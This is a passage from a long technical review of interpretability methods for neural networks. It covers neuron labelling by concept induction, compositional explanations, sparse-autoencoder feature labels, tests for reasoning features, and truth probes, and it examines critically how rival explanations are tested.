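The paper is also unclear about what counts as firing. It sets the threshold at 80% of the neuron's maximum, but its percentages probably include any activation above zero, which makes "confirmed" a weaker verdict than it sounds. The paper reports that 91% of the crosswalk photographs in the final test activated neuron 1, but their median activation was 4.13, so at least half of them fell below the neuron's threshold of 8.72. In the paper's results, the median for other photographs is also above zero exactly when more than half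 of them count as active, which fits a cutoff of zero.

### Several confirmed labels for one neuron

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) compared these labels with those of two other methods on the same network. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose each label from 20,000 common English words. For the other method, they gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in positive and negative photographs and asked what set the positive ones apart. The table shows how often each of five neurons fired on photographs found with its own label and, after the slash, with the same method's other labels.

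| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk (89% / 29%) | restaurants (32% / 34%) | street scene (92% / 30%) |
| 3 | night table (90% / 57%) | dresser (95% / 66%) | bedroom (98% / 63%) |
| 8 | shower stall and cistern (100% / 53%) | restaurants (24% / 38%) | bathroom (99% / 48%) |
| 18 | slope (92% / 70%) | dining (93% / 74%) | outdoor scenery (92% / 74%) |
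| 30 | teapot and saucepan (81% / 48%) | bed (29% / 36%) | kitchen (91% / 42%) |

All three labels for neuron 3 were confirmed and passed the Mann-Whitney test, as did "pillow", ECII's second choice in the 2023 study. Night tables, dressers and pillows are all common in bedrooms, and "bedroom" is one of the scenes the network was trained to recognise. Pictures of a pillow in a shop window, or of a bedroom with no furniture except a bed, would help to separate the four labels, but the test was not designed to include them.

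Neuron 18 shows a different weakness in the confirmation rule. "Slope" and "dining" describe quite different photographs, yet both were confirmed. The neuron fires on 70% or more of the photographs for other labels, so almost any label is already close to the 80% needed for confirmation. The rule also measures only precision, so it doesn't penalize a label that misses most of what the neuron responds to. Neuron 1 also fired on photographs found by searching for "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant", which fits "street scene" better than "crosswalk".

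Which method did best depends on what one counts:

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Of these, significant in the Mann-Whitney test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different labels among those confirmed | 19 | 5 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues rank concept induction first, partly because it produced the most distinct labels. But several neurons can share a correct label, so having more distinct labels is not necessarily better. GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for more neurons, and most of those labels named whole scenes. Concept induction was at a disadvantage because the researchers had linked the photographs to the hierarchy only through the objects in them, not the scene. It therefore labeled neuron 30 "teapot and saucepan", while GPT-4 could label it "kitchen".

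The same paper also reports on simple classifiers trained to detect each concept from the activations of all 64 neurons. The classifier for paper towels was right on 92% of test photographs, although neuron 60, whose label includes paper towels, had not fired on any of its new photographs. A layer can therefore contain information about a concept that a particular neuron doesn't respond to.

### Measured properties instead of objects

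In their 2023 paper, Dalal and colleagues admitted that they had chosen objects as the vocabulary mostly for convenience, and that the neurons might respond to lines, contrast or colour instead. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tried a vocabulary of such visual properties in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, using networks trained to recognise crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases. Earlier work had shown that such networks can often classify a photograph from a 20-by-20-pixel patch showing little except background. On one dataset of crops and weeds, they classified about 91% of these patches correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

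Nobody could label a patch like that with objects, so the researchers described it with numbers. A program computed 338 measurements in 13 families, covering such things as edges, texture and the distribution of brightness. They divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made every interval a class in an ontology. An explanation can then look like this:

$$\text{Image}\sqcap\exists\text{hasGabor}_2.[0.105,\,0.150]$$

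It applies to any patch whose second Gabor measurement, a response to texture at a particular scale, lies between 0.105 and 0.150. The researchers again took strongly and weakly activating images as examples, but used the program CELOE for the search. They tested the resulting explanations on the 30% of patches they had held back. An explanation passed if the Mann-Whitney test was significant and the effect was large enough:

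$$\delta=\Pr(a^+>a^-)-\Pr(a^+<a^-)\ \ge\ 0.33$$

Here $a^+$ is the activation on a random patch that fits the explanation, and $a^-$ is the activation on a random patch that does not. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.33 means that the fitting patch activates the neuron more strongly about two times in three. Of the 48,013 explanations tested, 13,164 (27.4%) passed.

These explanations look nothing like "crosswalk" or "night table", but the vocabulary may not be the only reason, because the two lines of work also use different images, networks, layers and search programs. The agricultural study allows a better comparison because Dalal and colleagues gave CELOE one family of measurements at a time. Each neuron's positive and negative patches stayed the same and only the vocabulary changed, so a neuron could receive one explanation in terms of edges and another in terms of texture.

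The paper notes that a neuron can have validated explanations from several families, and its totals imply that some do. For the sugarcane dataset, the researchers selected 50 neurons in each of 12 layers for each of five patch positions, 3,000 selections in all. They validated 4,057 explanations, at most one per family for each selection, so some neurons must have passed with two or more families. These explanations need not agree on every patch, though a patch with a busy texture will usually have many edges too. Passing the test shows that each explanation is associated with the activation, but not which property the neuron responds to.

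Some vocabularies produced no explanation. When CELOE had only Zernike moments, a set of 72 measurements of shape, all 7,759 runs that gave a result returned "Thing", the class that contains everything. Either those measurements have little to do with the neurons, or CELOE failed to find a useful combination in the 60 seconds allowed for each run.

Pass rates for different families should also be compared with care, because the families were not all tested at the same depths. Explanations about edges passed most often, at 64.5%, followed by Gabor texture at 60.9%. The researchers had asked a language model which families to test at each depth, and it assigned these two only to the shallowest of the three, where explanations generally passed more often. Tamura texture, which measures properties such as coarseness and contrast, was tested at all three depths, and its rate fell from 55.2% at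 the shallowest to 33.6% at the deepest.

### Formulas for the part of an image that activates a neuron

The labels so far describe a whole photograph or patch. Compositional explanations, which Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas introduced in 2020, describe where in the image a neuron fires. They rely on datasets in which people have marked the pixels of each object, colour or scene. The neuron's activations form a coarse map, which researchers enlarge to the size of the image. They usually keep only the region with the top 0.5% of activations, then look for the logical formula whose pixels overlap most with it, measured by IoU.

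A formula joins concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT. For instance, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony" covers the pixels of tables in dining rooms and all the pixels of balconies. Programs build these formulas from left to right and normally stop at three concepts. With $c$ concepts and three connectives, the number of formulas is

$$c+3c(c-1)+9c(c-1)(c-2).$$

The 1,198 concepts of Broden, a widely used dataset, give about 15 billion such formulas, although many are rewordings of one another. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. The program scores each concept on its own, keeps the best few (often five), extends each of those in every possible way, and again keeps the best few. On Broden, it computes the IoU of about 54,000 formulas, fewer than one in 250,000.

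A concept that scores badly alone can score well in combination. For example, "table" covers many pixels where a neuron for dining tables is inactive, so the program may drop "table" before trying "table AND dining room".

### Finding the best formula

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to search the whole space without scoring every formula. For each unfinished formula, their program calculates the highest IoU that any extension of it could reach. If this is lower than an IoU that some other formula is certain to reach, the program discards the unfinished formula and all its extensions.

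The calculation separates pixels that carry one label from pixels that carry several. On the first kind, the effect of each connective is known exactly. AND, for example, removes all of them, since no such pixel can belong to two concepts. For the second kind the program works with limits. Suppose that a neuron fires on $N$ pixels with several labels in some image, that the formula so far covers $i$ of them, and that the next concept covers $j$. Then

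$$\max(i,j)\le |\text{OR}|\le \min(i+j,N),$$
$$\max(i+j-N,0)\le |\text{AND}|\le \min(i,j).$$

If $N$ is 10 and "table" covers 7 of these pixels while "white" covers 6, then "table AND white" must cover between 3 and 6, whatever the picture looks like. Similar limits apply to the pixels on which the neuron doesn't fire. For one network, the program estimated the IoU of over a hundred million formulas per neuron this way and had to compute it exactly for only 47 on average. The search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

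With the best formulas available for comparison, La Rosa and Gilpin report that beam search returned a non-optimal explanation for between 10% and 40% of neurons. These figures are for Broden, where concepts often overlap. They include some cases in which the two formulas had the same IoU and differed only in how they connected the concepts. If one leaves those out, beam search missed the highest score less often:

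| Network | Counted as non-optimal | Lower IoU than the best formula | Average IoU where the two differ, beam and best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073 and 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046 and 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039 and 0.041 |

Both the gains and the scores are small. Researchers in this field often treat a neuron as uninterpretable if its best IoU is below 0.04.

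When every formula fits this loosely, the one with the highest IoU may not be the most believable. For one ResNet18 neuron, beam search returned "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", with an IoU of 0.0687. The optimal formula was "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", with an IoU of 0.0691. The difference of 0.0004 is weak evidence that the neuron detects pink mountains. The guarantee of optimality covers only the IoU on this dataset, for formulas that use at most three of these concepts.

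### Formulas that tie

Many of the 15 billion formulas are equivalent to others, and La Rosa and Gilpin's program is designed to avoid this repeated work. It avoids building both "A OR B" and "B OR A", applies the distributive laws of logic when they lead to tighter limits, and stores recent formulas to avoid extending the same one twice. It doesn't look for every equivalence, because the checks would take more time than they save.

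The program also removes formulas with a part that has no effect. If no pixel in the dataset is marked as both cat and dog, "cat AND NOT dog" covers the same pixels as "cat". The researchers call such formulas degenerate. Their program records in advance which concepts never overlap and gives these formulas a score of zero, so that the shorter version ranks higher.

This is harmless for cats and dogs, since a pixel that shows a cat does not show a dog. But the program relies only on whether two concepts overlap in the dataset. It would treat "ball pit AND NOT dining room" the same way, because no photograph in Broden shows a ball pit in a dining room, although such a room could exist. Unlike a table of overlaps, an ontology could record that cats are never dogs without making the same claim about ball pits and dining rooms.

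Ball pits and dining rooms are La Rosa and Gilpin's own example of a tie. For one neuron, beam search and the optimal search returned two formulas with the same concepts and the same IoU:

| Part of an image | Beam search: (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room | Optimal search: (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit |
|---|---|---|
| flower outside a dining room | applies | applies |
| flower in a dining room | does not apply | does not apply |
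| ball pit outside a dining room | applies | applies |
| ball pit in a dining room (none in the dataset) | does not apply | applies |

La Rosa and Gilpin consider the second formula correct, because the first excludes ball pits in dining rooms and no photograph supports that exclusion. This criticism is fair, but the second formula has the same problem. It implies that the neuron would fire on a ball pit in a dining room, and no photograph supports that either. The two formulas tie on IoU, and the optimal search chose the second only because it reached it earlier. The program replaces its best formula only when it finds one with a higher IoU.

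The researchers acknowledge that several formulas can share the highest score, and suggest that a program could return every formula above some threshold. Three concepts can be present or absent in only eight combinations, so a program can easily check whether two formulas mean the same thing by comparing them on all eight. Formulas that agree every time are rewordings of each other. The two here have equal scores but are rival explanations, because they disagree on a combination that could occur in a real picture.

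## Finding inputs on which rival explanations disagree

Broden has no photograph of a ball pit in a dining room, so searching that dataset cannot distinguish between the two formulas. But anyone can compare the formulas to work out which picture is missing, then make it. This is even easier with a language model, because the missing input is just text.

### From a list of rivals to a test

The procedure is the same for any feature:

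1. Write down the rival explanations.
2. Find a kind of input on which their predictions differ.
3. Write several inputs of that kind.
4. Run the network on them and record the feature's activation.
5. Discard the explanations that predicted wrongly, add any new rival that the results suggest, and start again.

Suppose a feature has fired on "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", and four explanations remain. The table shows what each predicts for three new words.

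| Input | Days of the week, in any language | Capitalised words ending in -day | English names of days | English names of working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunday | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| lundi | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| Faraday | silent | fires | silent | silent |

Testing "sunday" first eliminates two of the four explanations whether or not the feature fires. If it fires, "lundi" decides between the remaining two, and if it doesn't, "Faraday" does. With $m$ rivals, one of them correct, finding the correct one takes only $\log_2 m$ tests if each test eliminates half of the remaining rivals. It takes at most $m-1$, because every separating input eliminates at least one.

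Testing "sunday" is faster, but the result is harder to interpret because the word differs from those already tested in two ways. It names a day of the weekend and has no capital letter. If the feature doesn't activate, it may represent "English names of days, capitalised", an explanation that isn't in the table. "Sunday" differs only in naming a day of the weekend, so its result is easier to interpret, though it may eliminate just one of the four explanations.

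One result is rarely conclusive, because features can misfire. Suppose a feature does what the correct explanation predicts on 90% of inputs. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ disagree about an input and the feature behaves as $E_1$ predicts, the odds in favour of $E_1$ rise by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{result}\mid E_1)}{P(\text{result}\mid E_2)}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}=9.$$

Three such results multiply the odds by 729 if the errors are independent. An input on which the explanations agree multiplies them by 1, so a thousand more texts about Monday would not help choose between the explanations. Errors are often not independent, since anything peculiar to Faraday can affect all three results if all three sentences are about him. It is better to use one sentence each about Faraday, Halliday and a shop called Holiday.

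### Negative examples that nearly fit

Random text seldom contains an input that separates two explanations, as the earlier calculations showed, so researchers look for hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble those that activate a feature but do not activate it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select such sentences by their similarity to activating ones and report that these sentences falsify explanations more effectively. The sentences also exposed biases in existing methods, which tend to produce explanations that are too broad.

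Ma and colleagues combine these tests with a different way of writing explanations. They divide each description into components and use a tree-based method to refine it over several rounds. Dividing the description helps when a feature responds to two unrelated patterns, because a counterexample to one component doesn't necessarily refute the other.

Close negatives, like the texts in McCann's discrimination score, distinguish two particular rival explanations only by chance. A researcher comparing two explanations can usually do better by writing a sentence on which they disagree.

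### Explainers that write their own tests

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates most of the procedure with GPT-5. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts that most strongly activate a feature and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. A program runs the text through the network, and GPT-5 uses the measured activation to decide whether to accept, reject or revise the explanation, or test it with another text. The loop ends when every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

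Neuronpedia's label for one feature of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, described English contractions ending in "n't". The feature stayed at zero on "won't" and "don't", and SAGE's final explanation was that it responds to the ending of "can't". Neuronpedia's label for a feature of Gemma-2-2B described synchronisation in multithreaded programs, especially locks. In SAGE's tests, that feature fired on locks in several programming languages but not on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door.

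Han and colleagues compared the two sets of explanations on ten features in each of four layers of three models. To measure generative accuracy, they had a language model write sentences from the explanation alone, then calculated the share that pushed the feature above half of its highest activation in the original excerpts. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. Predictive accuracy, the correlation between predicted and real activations on other text, differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia.

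The smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much the explanations improved. Generative accuracy is a form of precision, so it doesn't penalise a description that is too narrow. It also measures each explanation alone. A sentence about a meeting on Tuesday would confirm "days of the week" and "capitalised words ending in -day" equally. The correction to "can't" came from "won't" and "don't", on which the two labels disagreed. SAGE's instructions include negative controls, but its basic step doesn't require a text on which the explanations disagree. SAGE may also accept several explanations and report them as separate meanings of one feature, which is right only if a test has shown that they aren't competing descriptions of the same meaning.

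*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the test results to train the explainer, a language model that receives a feature's direction as input instead of examples. The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. Then it writes several candidate descriptions for each new feature, and another model writes texts to match each description. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on its texts. From each set of candidates, the researchers pick the one with the best score and another, usually the best of those that score clearly lower. They train the explainer to prefer the higher-scoring one, then repeat the whole process once with the improved explainer.

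The resulting descriptions had a generative accuracy of 27% to 58% on two layers from each of three models, compared with 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels. The new descriptions also scored higher than labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every layer, though sometimes by less than three percentage points.

A feature of Llama 3.1 8B shows both the value and a limit of this reward. GPT-5 had labelled the feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence full of such verbs did not activate it. SAEExplainer described it as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence listing three such titles, all apparently invented, activated it strongly. These results are good evidence against GPT-5's label. But "the capitalised word 'Hates'" also fits the sentence about films, and the reward doesn't push the explainer to drop the films from its description, because a film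 title containing "Hates" should activate the feature under either explanation. A dating profile that says "Hates mornings, loves coffee" would distinguish the two.

### The coffee features

Researchers can also start from published labels and find separating inputs by hand. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using SAE feature labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

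| Published label | Input that also activated the feature | Explanation it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| references to coffee | "coffin" | words containing the token "coff" |
| references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | "cup of poison" | whatever follows "cup of" or "drank" |
| the word "Morocco" and related concepts | "morsel", "morals" | words containing "mor" |
| exposure to hazards or influential experiences | exposure settings on a camera | the word "exposure" |

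These results refute the labels as written, but they don't establish the explanations in the last column. The result for "coffin" doesn't settle whether the feature detects only "coff" or both coffee drinks and "coff". Testing an input such as "espresso" would help decide. The drinks feature also doesn't fire on "coffee" by itself, although the label predicts that it should, so the label both misses an input that activates the feature and includes one that doesn't.

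One layer of the model contains five features with labels about coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label particularly well, such as "WiFi" for the café feature, and measured how strongly all five features responded to each set. If the labels captured the differences between the features, each set should have activated its own feature most, but only two of the five sets did. The terms chosen for the cultural significance feature produced a score of 1.09 on that feature, on a rescaled measure, and 4.16 on the feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms".

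The test used only ten terms per label, and it was unfair to the drinks feature, which depends on the words before a drink, because most of the drinks appeared without those words. The features may well differ in ways that the labels don't mention. Three features in different layers share the exact label "references to coffee" yet respond differently to the same text, so the label leaves out something about at least two of them. The researchers chose their examples to warn against hasty generalisation and don't claim that they are typical.

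### Reasoning, or words common in reasoning

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several teams have compared activations on this written reasoning with activations on other text to find features that represent reasoning. A feature that fires mostly on the written reasoning might represent reasoning, or it might represent words that are common in such text, such as "wait", "first" and "therefore". The comparison can't show which, because the words and the reasoning occur together.

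The 2026 paper *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* begins with a mathematical argument that sparse autoencoders favour the words. Suppose that the activations on reasoning text have the form

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}.$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ stands for a recurring cue such as "wait". The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. All $k$ directions are at right angles to each other. The autoencoder has one unit for each direction and sets the unit activations $z_i$ to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$.

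The solution moves each coordinate of $\mathbf{h}$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any coordinate smaller than that. The cue loses little and keeps an activation of $a-\lambda/2$. But the varying part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, so when $k$ is large, nearly all of it falls below the cutoff. The expected squared size of what survives is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

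With $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.2$ and 1,000 varying directions, the cue keeps an activation of 0.9, while the rest keeps less than 0.2% of its squared length. The paper proves a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

This result is a reason to take the rival explanation seriously, but it is not evidence about any real feature. It depends on the assumption that reasoning spreads evenly over many directions. If a reasoning step, such as checking an answer, had its own direction and recurred as often as "wait", the autoencoder would keep it for the same reason it keeps the cue.

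The experiments effectively set three conditions for a feature that represents reasoning. It should fire more on reasoning than on other text, it should not fire merely because other text contains the same words, and it should keep firing when someone expresses the same reasoning in different words.

For the first condition, the researchers compared 1,000 excerpts of reasoning with 1,000 from a general web corpus. They ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between a feature's average activations on the two sets divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning texts. The reasoning texts were either worked mathematics problems or answers to general questions.

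To test the second condition, they took the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them, and kept the result with the largest effect. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded, depending on the configuration.

An effect of only 0.2 standard deviations counted as a response, and taking the best of eight methods raises the count. In the 14 configurations that the paper reports in most detail, between 23% and 66% of candidates reached the stricter threshold of 0.8. A few words also don't always reproduce the full response. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, they raised the median activation from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. The words clearly affect many candidates, but other things may affect them too.

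For the features that didn't respond to inserted words, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro guess which pattern each one detected and write two kinds of counterexample. One was text with the pattern but without reasoning, which counted if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on the reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of reasoning text that had activated the feature, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The process stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds. The researchers examined 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

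One feature of Gemma-3-4B fired on text in which a writer plans aloud, and its counterexamples looked like this:

| Text | Contains reasoning | Contains "I need" or "I should" | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| sharing 17 candies, as a first-person plan | yes | yes | fires |
| sharing 17 candies, reworded without "I" | yes | no | nearly silent |
| checking car tyres, as a first-person plan | no, according to the study | yes | fires |

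The reworded candy problem is strong evidence because the arithmetic is the same but the feature barely responds. The text about tyres is weaker evidence. Its writer works out which tyre looks low, which many people would call reasoning, so "reasoning in the first person" remains a possible explanation. A better test would be a text that uses the same phrases without working anything out, perhaps an apology that begins "First, I need to say how sorry I am".

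The stopping rule also limits the conclusion. Gemini could write up to 50 candidates of each kind for a feature, so three successes show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Almost any short label has some exceptions, so a useful comparison would be how many features with uncontroversial labels, such as "days of the week", pass the same test.

A simpler comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. In the Gemma-3 models, the top 100 features for mathematics problems and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. Features for reasoning in general should appear on both lists, although the two sets of texts may call for different kinds of reasoning.

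The researchers limit their conclusion to single features selected by this kind of comparison. Some features may respond to both the words and the reasoning. A network may also spread its reasoning over many features or represent it in a form that no single direction captures.

### Whether a truth probe detects truth

Truth probes are classifiers that score statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Most are linear, so each measures a single direction in the network. In 2023 and 2024, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, Collin Burns and colleagues, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes could separate well-known truths from falsehoods. The probes might instead detect statements that people commonly make, a rival explanation that applies to any feature labelled "true statements". Marks and Tegmark tested a version of this explanation in which the probe detects likely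 text.

Two papers from the following year explain why the question stayed open. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truths, because models learn by imitating what people write. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that most probes can only classify statements as true or false, with no third category for contested claims or for statements about things that never appeared in the training data.

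Old scientific errors can separate truth from common belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared falsehoods that people of a given era believed with falsehoods on the same topics that those people would have rejected. For Charles Darwin, one believed falsehood is that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They wrote 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 characters and scored them with a probe while Llama 3.3 70B played the character.

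Both kinds of statement are false, so a probe that detects only present-day truth should treat them alike. But when prompting or fine-tuning made the model play a character, the scores of the believed falsehoods rose relative to those of the other falsehoods, for all 15 characters. The believed falsehoods still scored lower than true statements. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, they scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted then and are true now.

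Fine-tuning had raised that score by only 0.05, so the believed falsehoods must already have scored about 0.38 in the unmodified model. A probe that responds partly to what people have written would produce this result, but the statements may also differ in other ways from the ones that set the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to belief, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear. A claim about the aether is also more likely to appear when the model is playing Darwin, so the experiment can't separate what the character believes from what text is likely to come next.

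von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a separate test for each of these rivals and for one more, that a probe detects whether an answer follows instructions. In every test, the true answer and the rival's preferred answer are different.

| Rival explanation | Set-up | Truth favours | The rival favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely text | earlier answers in the prompt are wrong, because a scoring rule rewards wrong answers | the right answer | the wrong answer |
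| what the character believes | the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 | 42 | 13 |
| following instructions | the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets | 13 in round brackets | 11 in square brackets |

All eight probes from earlier work failed at least one of these tests, so "truth" alone doesn't adequately explain what any of them detects.

The researchers also collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from an ordinary assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, every false answer followed a prompt to play a character and every true one followed a prompt to be helpful, so a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the prompt. To rule this out, they placed both the true and false answers after the same character prompt, and many of the older probes then failed.

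To fix this, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts and on examples in which the correct answer breaks an instruction. This probe passed all three tests and separated true answers from false ones better than the other probes.

Even the new probe may detect what the assistant would normally say instead of what is true. The researchers discarded every question the ordinary assistant got wrong, because they wanted to catch models giving false answers to questions they can answer correctly. On the remaining questions, the true answer is always the assistant's normal answer. The likelihood test doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, since it makes a false answer likely within one prompt without making it something people commonly say. Popular misconceptions that the assistant normally repeats would be a better test, because a probe for truth should give them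 low scores and a probe for the assistant's normal answers should give them high ones.

### What constructed inputs can miss

Inputs constructed to activate a feature can be unlike anything the network normally receives. The sentence with three film titles activated its feature at 12.4, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded. Neuronpedia's records cover a limited amount of text, so this doesn't prove the sentence is abnormal. But an explanation that fits extreme inputs may fit ordinary ones less well.

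Inserting words into a passage creates a similar difficulty, because it also makes the passage less coherent, and a feature might respond to the incoherence. Adding unrelated words to the same passages would show whether it does. Sturgeon and colleagues used this kind of control when they gave the model facts about a character's life to make it take on that character. Neutral facts, and facts shuffled from other characters, did not have the same effect.

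A test can also fail because a language model misreads the explanation. If it takes "working days" to mean days on which somebody works, it may write about a busy Saturday in a shop, which doesn't test the label as the researcher meant it. Using one model throughout, as SAGE does, can hide such mistakes, because the model that wrote the explanation may read it in the same unusual way when it writes the test. Someone who doesn't know the activations should check whether each input really fits one explanation and not the other. A language model first checked the answers given in character, and one of the researchers then verified them by hand.

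The hardest problem is that researchers can only compare explanations that someone has proposed. Asking a language model for more helps up to a point. When Han and colleagues raised the number of initial explanations from five to ten, predictive accuracy rose from 0.648 to 0.664, but fifteen gave only 0.667, and many of the additional explanations were redundant. Testing the feature on randomly chosen ordinary text also helps, because the text may include inputs that few people would think to test, such as "coffin" for a feature labeled "references to coffee". If the feature fires on a passage that none of the remaining explanations covers, the correct explanation is not among them.

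## Testing what a feature does by changing it

Testing new inputs cannot distinguish between explanations that agree about every input and differ only about how the network computes the feature's value. Suppose a feature fires whenever adding two two-digit numbers requires a carry from the last digits, as in 27 + 64 = 91. One explanation is that the feature fires when the last digits add up to more than 9, as 7 and 4 do. Another is that it fires when the answer's last digit is smaller than the first number's last digit, as 1 is smaller than 7.

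Call the last digits $a$ and $b$. If they add up to 10 or more, the answer ends in $a+b-10$, which is less than $a$ because $b$ is at most 9. Otherwise the answer ends in $a+b$, which is at least $a$. The explanations therefore agree on every such addition.

The two explanations still describe the network differently, and a researcher can test them with an intervention. If some part of the network stores the answer's last digit, the researcher can change that digit from 1 to 9 while the network processes 27 + 64. A feature that compares the digit with 7 should then switch off, because 9 is not smaller than 7, while a feature that depends on the sum of 7 and 4 should stay on. No input creates this situation, since 27 + 64 always ends in 1, so the researcher has to change the digit inside the network, much as someone can bypass the first detector in Sober's machine.

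### What activates a feature, what computes it and what it causes

A short label such as "carry" can stand for three claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | For the carry feature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| what activates it | it fires when the last digits add up to more than 9 | run additions and read the feature |
| what computes it | the network compares the answer's last digit with the first number's | change earlier parts of the network and read the feature |
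| what it causes | it raises the answer's tens digit by 1 | change the feature and read the answer |

An explanation can correctly describe when a feature activates but be useless for predicting what changing the feature will do. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model. Its value is −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. "Gender of the subject" describes the neuron's activations on every input, but changing its value would have no effect on the model's output, including its pronouns.

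Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. If a label predicts a feature's activations on new text, that is evidence of a correlation, but a claim about what the feature controls needs an intervention.

### Swapping a value between two runs

The standard intervention for testing what a feature causes is the interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run of the network into another. Huang and colleagues explain it with a neuron labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is":

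1. Check that the model answers the prompt correctly for every year in the test.
2. Run the source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation $z$.
3. Run the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with $z$ and let the rest of the network continue as usual.
4. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should be 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron does not carry it, at least for this task.
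5. Repeat with many pairs of years.

The share of pairs that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For $N$ pairs,

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[M_{a\leftarrow z_j}(b_j)=y_j\big],$$

where $M_{a\leftarrow z_j}(b_j)$ is the model's answer to the base prompt $b_j$ with the neuron set to $z_j$, and $y_j$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't.

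In the year task, the predicted answer is the source's answer, so copying the whole layer across would also succeed. The carry allows a more demanding test. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which needs no carry, copying only the carry should produce 81, which is not the answer to either addition.

IIA, like scores computed from examples, cannot distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions for every case tested. "Years" and "four-digit numbers" get the same score on the year prompts, so a researcher would need another task, such as completing "The number after 2000 is", to tell them apart.

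### The intervention test of GPT-4's labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues applied this method to the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL. They chose a few broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 27% of the labels. They wrote two tasks for each concept. One task for locations was to complete "The capital of Canada is". They swapped single neurons and groups of neurons, and compared three ways of choosing a group: by the scores of GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how well each neuron's activation separated words for the concept from other words in the test.

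On most tasks, changing neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as changing random ones. Neurons labelled with numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than those chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer.

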